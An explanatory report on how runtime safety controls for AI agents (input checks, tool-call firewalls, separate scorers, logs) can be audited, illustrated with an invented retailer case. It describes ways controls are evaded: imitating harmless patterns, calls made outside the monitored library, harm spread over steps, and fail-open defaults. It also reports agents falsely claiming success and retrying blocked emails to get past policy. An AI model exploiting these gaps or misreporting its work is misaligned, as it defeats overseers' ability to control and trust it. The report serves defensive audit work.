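# Auditability of Runtime Safety Controls in Deployed AI Systems

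## What runtime safety controls are and what auditing them means

Runtime safety controls are checks that act on an AI system while people are using it. Some screen a request before the model processes it. Others score the model's output, hold an action until a person approves it, or shut the system down. They are especially important for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as databases and email accounts. Besides producing bad text, as a chatbot can, an agent can take harmful actions such as sending one customer's data to another.

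A company can announce that it has runtime safety controls, but customers, regulators and insurers have few ways to verify this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, found that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Auditing runtime controls means checking, from outside the company, whether they exist, follow the company's stated rules, and stop the harm they are meant to stop.

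### How runtime control differs from training and testing

Developers first try to make a model safe by training it, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample outputs and the training pushes the model toward the kind they rate well. Developers also use adversarial training, building attacks on the model and training it to resist them. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

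Testing before release is a separate step, in which testers run a finished version through tasks and attacks to inform the decision to release it. The results describe that version under the conditions the testers set up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has one principle of managing agents for such testing ("validated deployment") and another for the agent's later behaviour ("runtime assurance"). An agent keeps information across sessions and takes in outside material, so it may stop behaving as it did when its operator approved it.

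A runtime control acts on an AI system's behavior without changing the model's parameters. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, a safety system for small language models, define the field as intervention during execution. In their design, the deploying company keeps its rules and thresholds in a configuration that it can revise without retraining the model. According to Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, a runtime control can allow an action, deny it, delay it, escalate it to a person or reshape it. The definition excludes policy documents and after-the-fact audits, neither of which can change what the system is about to do.

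When a model refuses a request because of its training, the refusal is the only evidence an auditor has, and nobody can identify the rule behind it. A runtime control can log the time, the rule it applied and the outcome.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such controls. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that safety is not a property of the model at all, and that the surrounding system should enforce it without trusting the model. The paper also estimates, from the titles of 28,560 papers at three leading machine learning conferences, that 8 to 12 times as many papers address training-time alignment as deployment-time controls, though titles are a rough guide to content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leans toward layering filters and monitors around a safety-trained model, because runtime safeguards fail too, especially against attackers who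 optimise against them.

### One request through a pipeline

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads customer records and sends emails. The retailer and its figures are invented, but OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists querying customer databases, sending emails and handing a service ticket to a human among the typical uses of an agent's tools. The retailer's agent handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, meaning that carrying them out would expose private data or help someone commit fraud.

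One of the 100 is a polite message whose writer says she is helping her father with his account. She asks the agent to send his home address and recent orders to an email address that is not on file. The message then passes through the retailer's pipeline, the chain of runtime controls from incoming request to final outcome.

1. An input check compares the message with patterns of known attacks, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions. Nothing matches, and the pipeline admits the request.
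2. A classifier sorts it as a request for account data. That brings the retailer's stricter rules for personal information into force.
3. The pipeline retrieves the father's record and finds enough in it to support a reply.
4. The agent drafts the email and calls the email tool. Before the tool runs, a safety scorer, which is a component separate from the agent, rates the proposed email for risk on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.86. The retailer's threshold for emails with personal data is 0.80, so the rule requires a hold.
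5. The pipeline blocks the tool call. This is the enforcement step, and without it the score and the rule would have changed nothing.
6. A human reviewer reads the draft, notices the unfamiliar address and rejects the email. The agent writes a new reply asking that the account holder get in touch himself. A last check releases it.

Each step also writes a decision record, a log entry that lists who or what made the decision, the rule applied, the evidence used and the outcome. The audit log collects these records.

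Four of the decisions in this sequence (admission, routing, evidence and release) follow the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, who built it for a system that answers from retrieved documents in single exchanges and does not send emails. The check on the tool call is similar to those in OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, which describes automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tool behaviour, as well as human approval for sensitive actions. These checks and approvals determine whether a run continues, pauses or stops.

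### Catch rate, false alarm rate and coverage

Three measures describe how well a control performs. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the control flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that passes through the control.

In the simple case, every request reaches the retailer's scorer. If the scorer flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests, its catch rate is 90%. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it raises 9,999 false alarms. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. Here they would face 10,089 flagged requests a day, fewer than 1% of them harmful. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 42 people working eight-hour days.

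Zhou and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through a small model, with and without their pipeline. Without it, the model's trained refusals blocked 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. With it, 88% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones were blocked. On the retailer's traffic, a 10.5% false alarm rate would stop about 105,000 harmless requests a day, although the test prompts may well have been harder to judge than questions about late parcels. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Aegis, their own group's firewall for tool calls. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the retailer would still get about 12,000 false alarms a day, and 48 hand-picked attacks are weak evidence for a catch rate.

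Now suppose the scorer sits only on the email tool, and 600,000 of the million requests lead to an email, so coverage is 60%. If harmful requests are spread evenly, 60 of them reach the scorer, which flags 54. The retailer could truthfully report a 90% catch rate on the cases its scorer examined, while 46 of the day's 100 harmful requests went through. An attacker who noticed the gap would avoid email, and the scorer would catch none of that attacker's requests.

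Ordinary engineering choices can create gaps of this kind. According to OpenAI's documentation, its agent toolkit runs output checks only on the last agent in a workflow, but runs a check attached to a tool every time an agent calls that tool. A developer who splits one agent into two may therefore lose the output check on the first.

A real company would not know that there were 100 harmful requests in total. It sees only the ones that its controls flag and the ones that later produce complaints, so it cannot calculate its catch rate from its own traffic.

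### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose one of the missed emails went out, and the next day a customer complained that the retailer had sent his order history to a stranger. Nian and colleagues build their argument on a nearly identical case and draw three questions from it: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They then distinguish three ideas that people often confuse.

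The goal of auditing is accountability, which means an auditor can determine whether a system followed policy and assign responsibility for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five dimensions, from recoverable actions to the integrity of the record. Auditing means reconstructing what the system did and comparing it with the policy.

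They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability alone is not enough, however. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that courts, regulators or citizen groups must still understand and use the information that audits produce. The retailer could keep a flawless log of the leaked email and still face no consequences if nobody with power over the retailer acts on the log.

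Observability differs from auditability, though it uses some of the same data. It lets an operator see what a system is doing, usually to find faults. The retailer's engineers may have a dashboard that shows every prompt and every tool call with its running time. To investigate the complaint about the leaked email, they would also need to know whether a reviewer approved the email, which category of data it contained and on whose behalf the agent was acting. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can lack all of this information, as well as any protection against later changes to the record. Engineers may accept an unprotected record in a tool they run themselves, but an outsider has no reason to accept one.

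*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Measuring the scorer's catch rate on a set of test emails is evaluation, while confirming that the threshold was 0.80 on the day of the leak is verification. The paper proposes audits that include both, are carried out by a third party with deep access to non-public information, and are graded by how much assurance they can give.

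Diakopoulos is less strict about requiring a third party. An internal audit can have value if the unit conducting it has enough power and independence, but a product team's examination of its own product is better called "evaluation" or "assurance". The stricter requirement is the useful one for an outsider who doubts the retailer's word. An independent audit is a check of stated claims and rules by a party that neither built nor runs the system and can report what it finds.

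Auditors can work before deployment as well as after it, so timing only partly distinguishes the two activities. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users' behaviour change, so an audit of runtime controls has to account for those changes. Their proposal covers developers of the most capable models but not companies that only deploy them, such as the retailer. They add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited.

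### The case for structured controls

A structured control has a fixed place in the pipeline, a scorer separate from the model, a stated threshold and a log. The argument for this design is that it lets an outsider determine whether a deployed system has working safety controls without relying on the operator's word. This argument depends on seven premises.

1. Safety decisions can be tied to fixed points. An email either leaves the retailer's system or does not, and there is a place in the software where that happens. Zhou and colleagues observe that a system with no explicit admission decision has in effect admitted every request.

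2. A separate scorer gives a judgement that does not rest on the model's own word. Casper and colleagues call for monitoring that runs independently of the agent instead of relying on its reports. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* collects 31 undisputed cases in which a model or agent reported success although the result was broken, incomplete, made up or harmful.

3. An explicit threshold turns that judgement into a checkable rule. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs human approval for any order above €5,000. The retailer's rule has the same form, with a risk score of 0.80 in place of the sum of money.

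4. A log lets an outsider decide whether the operator followed the rule. If each record holds the score, the threshold and the outcome, an auditor can go through the emails that scored 0.80 or more and look for any that went out without approval.

5. The log is true, complete and readable. The auditor's search is only as good as the entries, and a person has to be able to make sense of them. Casper and colleagues list this last quality, which they call legibility, as a principle of its own beside auditability.

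6. Following the rules shows that the controls work. On this premise, if the retailer held every email that its rule told it to hold, its customers' data was safe from the harm that the rule addresses.

7. The auditor can see enough and say what it finds. Diakopoulos makes the force of an audit depend on the auditor's independence, access and methods. At the retailer, that calls for someone who can open the log, question the people who chose 0.80, and publish the answer even if the retailer would prefer otherwise.

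## Fixed decision points: where the system must commit to an outcome

The first premise is that a company can tie its safety decisions to fixed points in its software, where an outsider can later look for them. At each of these decision points, the system must commit to a safety-relevant outcome. In the retailer's system, one comes just before the email tool runs.

If a company leaves out the check at a fixed decision point, the system still commits to an outcome there. Zhou and colleagues observe this about admission, and it also holds for release, where a system with no check in effect releases every response the model generates. The concept is therefore useful to an auditor, who can go through the places where something irreversible happens and ask which rule applies at each. An answer of "none" is a definite finding that everything gets through at that point.

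### The four decisions in SAFESHIELD

In SAFESHIELD, their pipeline for single exchanges, Zhou and colleagues separate four decisions by the moment at which the system can make each one.

| Decision | Question | When the system can make it | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter the system? | On arrival, before any other processing | Admit or reject |
| Routing | Which handling rules apply? | After admission, before the system settles how to answer | A route |
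| Evidence | Is there enough material to support an answer? | Before the model answers, for requests that need sources | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Release | May this response go out? | After the model answers, before delivery | Release or block |

What a decision can control depends on when the system makes it. An admission check can block an attack before it reaches the model, but it cannot evaluate the answer because the model hasn't written one yet. A release check can evaluate the answer, but by then the model has processed the attack, and an agent may already have acted on it.

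Earlier decisions constrain later ones in three ways. Under gating, a request rejected at an early decision never reaches the later ones. Under what the paper calls policy conditioning, an early decision selects the rules for later steps. For example, a message that suggests a risk of self-harm brings in a special instruction for the model. A wrong route brings in the wrong instruction. On 2,002 banking queries with 77 possible intents, the classifier chose wrongly about one time in six. Under evidence propagation, the system sends the passages it retrieved before answering to the release check, which compares the answer with them. A later decision still applies its own criterion and can block an answer to a request that passed every earlier stage.

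An auditor also needs to know the order of checks within a decision. SAFESHIELD's admission stage has a list of harmless patterns, a set of rules for known attacks and a classifier. The stage immediately admits any request that matches a harmless pattern, without running the other two checks. An attacker who can imitate a harmless pattern therefore bypasses the classifier, however high its catch rate.

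### What happened when Zhou and colleagues removed the links

Zhou and colleagues tested gating with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the difference. They ran 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts through a pipeline built around Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with two output checks unrelated to the question switched off. Every prompt ran under two conditions. In one, a rejection at admission ended processing, while in the other, the pipeline computed and recorded the same rejection but continued processing.

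Without enforcement, the share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% (163 requests) to 54.0% (108 requests). The share of benign requests it refused hardly changed (10.0% against 9.5%). On 70 prompts, only one of the two pipelines was right. The enforced pipeline was right on 62 of these, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The admission records were the same in both conditions, so an auditor who read only those records could not have told the pipelines apart, even though the one without enforcement let 55 more harmful requests through.

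An experiment on evidence propagation used 200 paired examples and withheld the retrieved passages from the release check alone. The check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, nearly all because it blocked good answers. It blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%, while the answers it released were about as faithful to their sources as before. In this experiment, withholding the passages made the system less useful, but there was little sign that the system became more dangerous.

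A further experiment removed whole stages and tested the system on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. With every stage running, 0.25% of the attacks succeeded, which is one request. Removing the output stage did not change this rate. Removing the input stage raised it to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%. The output stage is therefore a backup, and its effect doesn't show on this test while the input stage works because most HarmBench requests are obviously harmful.

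This makes it hard to verify that a listed control does anything, because a company could disable its output check and get the same HarmBench score. To test the output check, a tester has to switch off the earlier stage or use harmless-looking requests that lead to harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues' own stress test included 120 scenarios about unsafe outputs. SAFESHIELD handled 84 of them (70%) correctly, its lowest score for any group of scenarios.

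The system's own developers produced all these results, using one main model and one retrieval set-up, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other systems. The direction of the gating result should, because a rejection that has no consequences cannot stop a request.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers divide a control into a policy decision point, which determines whether an action may proceed, and a policy enforcement point, which applies that decision. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes companies that can score risk, classify data and detect anomalies, but whose workflows continue whatever the results, because they have not connected an enforcement point to the live path. The article gives no figures on how common this is, but the gating experiment reproduces the situation.

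Some products make enforcement a setting. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied Oathpost, a control layer for agents. Before a tool runs, a client library sends a request to a decision service, which returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. The company puts each agent role into one of two modes. In "enforce" mode, a denied call does not run. In "observe" mode, the service records the denial and the call runs anyway. An auditor can tell the modes apart only by reading a separate field in the record for the decision that took effect. A count of denials would be misleading because it would include calls that ran.

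A second setting determines what happens when the decision service gives no answer. A role that fails closed refuses the call, while one that fails open lets it run and leaves a marker that no decision exists. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles in enforce mode. A company that kept this default could truthfully state that its policy forbids an action, even though the action would run whenever the service was down or overloaded. Each of the service's worker processes handles at most 64 requests at a time and rejects any beyond that.

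Shaw then tested the service under 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network cuts and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that fails closed would not have run those calls, even where the record showed ALLOW. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot treat a recorded decision as proof that the call ran.

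The more dangerous error would be a call that ran without permission. In a separate set of 17,810 calls under three of the faults, Shaw found no case in which an enforcing role set to fail closed ran a call without a recorded ALLOW. The tests ran on a single laptop and cover one design, but they show that enforcement can keep working when the parts around it fail, if the company has set it to fail closed. An auditor therefore has to check that setting as well as the rule.

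### Checks between a tool call and its execution

In AI agents, the point between a tool call and its execution is a natural place to enforce safety controls. A model cannot send an email or query a database itself. It produces a tool call, which is text containing the tool's name and arguments, and other software carries it out. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) observes that most current frameworks pass the call on with little or no checking.

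The Aegis firewall modifies the client library that connects an agent to its model, so that execution pauses at each tool call. A gateway then extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns of known dangers, such as database injection and leaks of personal data. It then applies the company's own rules and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending. A pending call pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while a person decides.

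The evidence on speed, a common worry about such checks, is reassuring. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. According to Yuan and colleagues, one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds, while the model's own response time was roughly 1,000 to 30,000 milliseconds. They measured the delay on a local deployment and excluded any wait for a human reviewer. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that a comparable product evaluates typical rules in under a millisecond per call. Both products' figures are for rules and patterns, which take little compute to check.

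Other designs add decision points around the tool call. *Governed MCP* (2026) sends every call through six checks in a fixed order, starting with the call's format and the agent's level of trust. An agent from an unverified source cannot run system commands, whatever the arguments, so the pipeline can refuse them without judging what they mean. *ToolGuardian* (2026) decides whether to admit a tool into the system before any task begins. It examines the tool's observed behaviour and source code as well as its description, since the description may omit some of the tool's capabilities.

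SAFESHIELD's four decisions are therefore not a standard list, and Zhou and colleagues say the decisions describe only the setting studied. The retailer would have to draw up its own list, and an auditor would have to check that list for omissions before checking any individual rule.

### The precedent in control engineering

Long before language models, engineers put fixed checks around components they did not trust. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, an architecture meant to let factories install new control software without endangering the plant. The new software runs in "application units", which can communicate with one another directly but with the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit. Sha and colleagues call this restriction a necessary condition for the safety unit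 to hold the new software in a safe state. They demonstrated the idea with a controller that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on its end, and invited the audience to put bugs into the controller while it ran.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the same design in aviation, where a monitor watches the aircraft's state and the commands it receives, and a backup controller takes over when necessary. In a May 2016 case, the untrusted component was a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

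This design is attractive for auditing because the checker is generally easier to verify than the main controller. The checker only has to keep the system safe and does not have to fly well. Engineers also do not have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This would ease the problem of short-lived audit findings that Brundage and colleagues raise. If the retailer replaced its model but left a verified check in place, an auditor could keep the findings about that check.

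The comparison is limited because the aircraft's monitor can use equations of motion to calculate whether a recovery is still possible, while no equation determines whether an email exposes somebody's private life. Hobbs and colleagues note that even the monitor's guarantee fails when the real aircraft departs too far from the equations. Some of the retailer's rules could be nearly as exact as an altitude limit, such as a rule that account data may go only to an address on file, but checking the rest depends on a scorer that can be wrong. The Simplex rule about communication still applies directly because it needs no equations. It requires the checker to be on the only path out.

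### Harm that builds up over many steps

Decision points work best when a single step causes the harm. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in other cases with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the rule "do not hit the wall", but it can no longer stop in time. They distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set from which the system can keep satisfying it. In their simplest model, where the maximum braking is one unit, a car at distance *d* from the wall is safe only if its speed is at most √(2*d*), so a check that measures only distance will pass some cars that are certain to crash.

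Now suppose the woman who wants her father's data spreads her request over three weeks. She asks the retailer's agent to confirm a street name, then a recent order, then the town for a delivery. Each reply scores well below 0.80, and no single email commits the system to the leak. A pipeline like SAFESHIELD processes each request independently, so it would not take her earlier messages into account.

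One remedy is to give the decision point a record of earlier steps. Nian and colleagues mention a rule that no external network call may follow access to a certain class of data unless the data has first been sanitised. The rule concerns a sequence, but a pipeline can enforce it at one fixed point, the network call. *AgentTrust* (2026) combines 170 rules with detection of seven multi-step attack chains. A record of earlier steps also helps with retries. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's draft email, and the agent tries again with altered text and gets human approval. Someone who saw only the last decision could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or evaded the policy.

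Such rules are as checkable as any others if the pipeline keeps a record of the earlier steps. But they cover only the sequences someone anticipated, which are unlikely to include three innocent questions about a delivery. The premise is weakest here, because a fixed decision point can apply a rule about accumulated harm only if someone can first define what accumulates.

### Activity that passes no decision point

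Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not protect against tool calls that an agent makes outside the modified client library. Aegis would not log such a call either, so the log would look the same as if the call had never happened. Sha and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the application units no other route.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews tool calls before they run and blocks those it judges risky, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. However, Anthropic's engineers explain that fixed rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier. A built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and users can add their own rules. This fixed list is also a decision point, and it is easy to audit. But allowing tools because they cannot change anything leaves a gap, since reading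 a confidential file is the first step in leaking it, even though it changes nothing.

The users' own settings are harder to defend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Users refused only 3% of the agent's individual requests, compared with 39% of the plans it submitted for approval. Most of the individual requests may well have been harmless, but the low refusal rate gives an auditor little reason to assume that users were reading them. Auto mode addresses part of this problem by dropping user rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

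Another response is to enforce the rules at the network boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a design that does this, on the reasoning that most of an agent's lasting effects ultimately require an outbound request. This check would stop an email that had avoided Aegis, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from deleting the retailer's local files.

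### Review after the fact

Companies can also let an action run, record it and judge it later. This later review is not a decision point for that action, because the email has already been sent. However, Nian and colleagues note that a later reviewer can combine captured evidence from several systems, whereas a runtime check can act only within its own boundary. A weekly review of all messages about the father's account might well reveal the three questions that passed one at a time.

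Whether a check can wait until after execution depends on whether the company can undo the action. The retailer can reclaim a wrongly paid refund, so it might reasonably pay small refunds at once and review them at the end of the day, but it cannot take back a home address once it has been disclosed. ISACA's article identifies the main architectural problem as deciding which checks must finish before execution and which can wait. For an auditor, this is itself a safety decision, and the retailer should be able to explain why it allowed each action to proceed before its check was complete. If the later review can block an account or reverse a payment, that decision is also a fixed point for the auditor to examine.

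### Fixed points and checks that change

Critics can argue that fixed controls don't adapt as attackers do, and some evidence supports them. Yuan and colleagues concede that their patterns may miss new kinds of attack, and all six of Aegis's false alarms on 500 harmless calls were legitimate database queries that happened to contain an "or" condition. The complaint is old in control engineering. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Simplex design for self-driving cars could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping completely, and that its caution reduced performance even when nothing was wrong.

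Some guardrails instead generate their own checks. Nian and colleagues describe AGrail, in which cooperating language models refine the safety checks while the agent is in use. This could catch attacks that no one had written a rule for, but by their account AGrail keeps no durable audit record, which is a serious problem for outside auditors. If the retailer's guardrail had rewritten its email rule overnight without keeping a copy, an auditor investigating the leaked order history could test the new rule but not find out whether the old one required a hold. The guardrail might also treat two identical emails differently on different days, and the auditor could not tell whether the change was an improvement or a fault.

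Saving every generated check, with the time it took effect, would let auditors reconstruct which check was in force at any given time. Testing would still be a problem, because a good result on Monday's check is weak evidence about the one generated on Thursday.

It is better to keep the decision point fixed and let other things vary. Zhou and colleagues designed SAFESHIELD so that a company can replace a classifier without changing which decisions the pipeline makes or how they constrain one another. Bansal and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain assumptions, the final action in their design for a car is always safe. When the car's machine-learning component proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the violated constraints and requests another proposal. It verifies the second proposal in the same way and uses its own fallback if that fails too. The proof assumes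 that the verification never passes an unsafe action, that a safe fallback always exists, and that the system stays within the conditions it was designed for.

A retailer could use this procedure by returning a blocked email to the agent with the reason it was blocked, then checking the new draft against the same rule. The proof would not apply, because the retailer's scorer will sometimes pass a harmful email. But the agent would have a chance to write an acceptable reply, and the auditor would still have only one rule to test, in one place.

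## Separate safety scorers: who judges the model's behaviour

The retailer's rule holds any email that scores 0.80 or more, so an auditor also has to check where the score comes from. The second premise is that the score does not depend on the model's assessment of its own behaviour. If the agent rated its own emails, someone who had manipulated it into sending a customer's address could probably manipulate it into giving a low score too.

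### What "separate" can mean

A company can separate a scorer from the model it checks in at least six ways, and each guards against a different failure.

| What is separate | What can go wrong if it is shared |
|---|---|
| Code | A fault that stops the agent's program also stops the scorer |
| Weights (learned parameters) | A trick that works on the agent also works on the scorer |
| Training data | Both lack examples of the same kind of harm |
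| Inputs | Text from the agent or an attacker persuades the scorer |
| Supplier | One company's mistakes and interests shape both |
| Team | The people who want to release the product also set the scorer's standards |

A scorer can receive different inputs from the agent it judges and still run on the same model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that is separated from the agent mainly by its inputs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tool results so that neither the agent's justifications nor text from a malicious web page can sway the decision. But the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model also made by Anthropic, so if a user had chosen Sonnet 4.6 for the agent, the agent and the classifier would have had the same weights.

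Removing text from the classifier's input can hide information it needs. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Even so, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went too far when Anthropic gave it the removed text. It had the fewest misses when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

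*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic scorer that depends more directly on the working model. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. Its second stage combines a probe with an external classifier. If the company replaced the model, an auditor could no longer rely on earlier findings about the probe. A whole stack of defences can also depend on one model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that mechanisms that look quite different may all be built around the same model, but it leaves whether they therefore fail together as an open empirical question.

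### Four kinds of scorer

Fixed rules, such as Aegis's patterns for dangerous tool calls, are the simplest kind of safety scorer. An auditor can read every rule, and the same input always gives the same result, but the rules miss anything they weren't written to cover. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports a miss rate of 52.9% for one rule layer on an external dataset of agent actions. Three model judges had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same dataset.

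To build a trained classifier, developers collect examples, label them as harmful or harmless, and train a model to reproduce the labels. An auditor can rerun a saved copy and, if the developer discloses them, examine the training examples and the instructions to the labellers. But the weights contain no rule that a person could read, and the meaning of the output can also be unclear. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests when its borderline label was counted as harmful, and 78.0% when it was not. The auditor therefore needs to know how the company treats that label.

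Other scorers take a written policy as part of their input and apply it to each case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, works this way, so a company can change the policy without retraining the model. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code also works this way. It combines fixed instructions with three parts that a customer can edit: a list of trusted systems, more than twenty rules on what to block, and the exceptions. An auditor can read all of this text, change a sentence and see which verdicts change.

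The wording given to a permission checker can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three products' checkers on recorded actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 such actions, Codex's missed 92% of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 80% of 35. Adding a statement of what the user had authorised cut the miss rates to 8%, 20–26% and 20% respectively, and also reduced false blocks. Substituting a stronger model from the same vendor did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell to one in 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

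A general model used as a judge answers a question without being given a policy. For one of its checks, *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) asks a language model to rate the safety risk of a response from 0 to 10 and return only the number. The prompt mentions "policy-violating content" but includes no policy. An auditor can read and rerun such a prompt, but can't read the standard behind the score, which is in the judge's weights. If another company hosts the judge, that company may also change or withdraw the model before the audit.

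### NEXUS: named rules with a learned score

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two kinds. Its monitor checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool and its arguments, the permissions needed, the cost, and whether the step is sensitive or irreversible.

Nine named rules then check for problems such as missing permissions, overspending or privileged actions triggered by untrusted input. An argument inspector searches the details for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses. Each problem gets a severity from low to critical. Separately, a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, produces a risk score from nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost, the number of network steps and whether it deletes anything. An auditor could write out the whole calculation on one page.

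NEXUS combines the results by going down a fixed list and taking the first line that applies.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, score of 0.75 or more | Block |
| One critical violation, score below 0.75 | Ask the user |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity violation | Return the plan for revision |
| None of the above, score of 0.70 or more | Ask the user |
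| Anything else | Allow |

Hossain and colleagues keep both the rules and the score because the rules detect and name violations, while the score grades the response. Every decision traces back to a rule, an inspector's finding or a score that crossed a stated threshold, and the score can't override two critical violations. In their view, this limit on the score makes the combination auditable.

The paper's ablation supports the division of labour. On 128 constructed test plans, the rules alone caught 94.2% of the unsafe ones and the score alone caught 37.9%. The paper's conclusion credits the rules with "perfect recall", but they missed six of 103 unsafe plans. The full system caught no more than the rules alone and had the same false alarm rate of 4%, or one of only 25 safe plans. The score did improve the choice among the four responses, which was right for 64.1% of plans with the score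 and 36.7% without it. The gain came from 35 plans where the score correctly changed the response from asking the user to blocking. A fixed rule that blocked after any critical violation would have made the same 35 corrections, so the result is weak evidence that the system needed a learned score.

The paper also describes training, validation and test sets that add up to 491 plans, but its benchmark has only 428, so some plans may have been used twice. Purely learned classifiers separated safe from unsafe plans slightly better than NEXUS did on this test, so the argument for the rules is that people can inspect them.

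Harder tests showed the limits of judging a plan alone. On 200 plans written without the rules' vocabulary in mind, NEXUS stopped 16 of the 35 that it should have allowed. GPT-4o, acting as a general judge, was more accurate on the same set but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. On AgentHarm, a public test with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, NEXUS flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Many of the paired tasks call the same tools, and the plans did not include the user's words. The retailer has the same problem, because the plan to look up a record and send an email is the same whether the request comes from the customer or a thief.

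An auditor should also find out who fills in the plan. If the agent itself marks a step as "not sensitive", the scorer still depends on the model's own label. A fixed table that assigns these labels to each tool would avoid this.

### Stated plans and explanations on demand

AUDITPLAN has the model that answers also make the safety judgement. Before each answer, the model writes a short plan in a fixed format, with a threat label (benign, jailbreak or leakage), an action (answer, refuse or deflect) and a list of constraints. The software hides the plan from the user and logs it. Jampani and colleagues object that external scorers add delay and that their judgements can differ from the model's. A scorer may block a request that the model would have answered safely, or admit one that leads to an unsafe answer.

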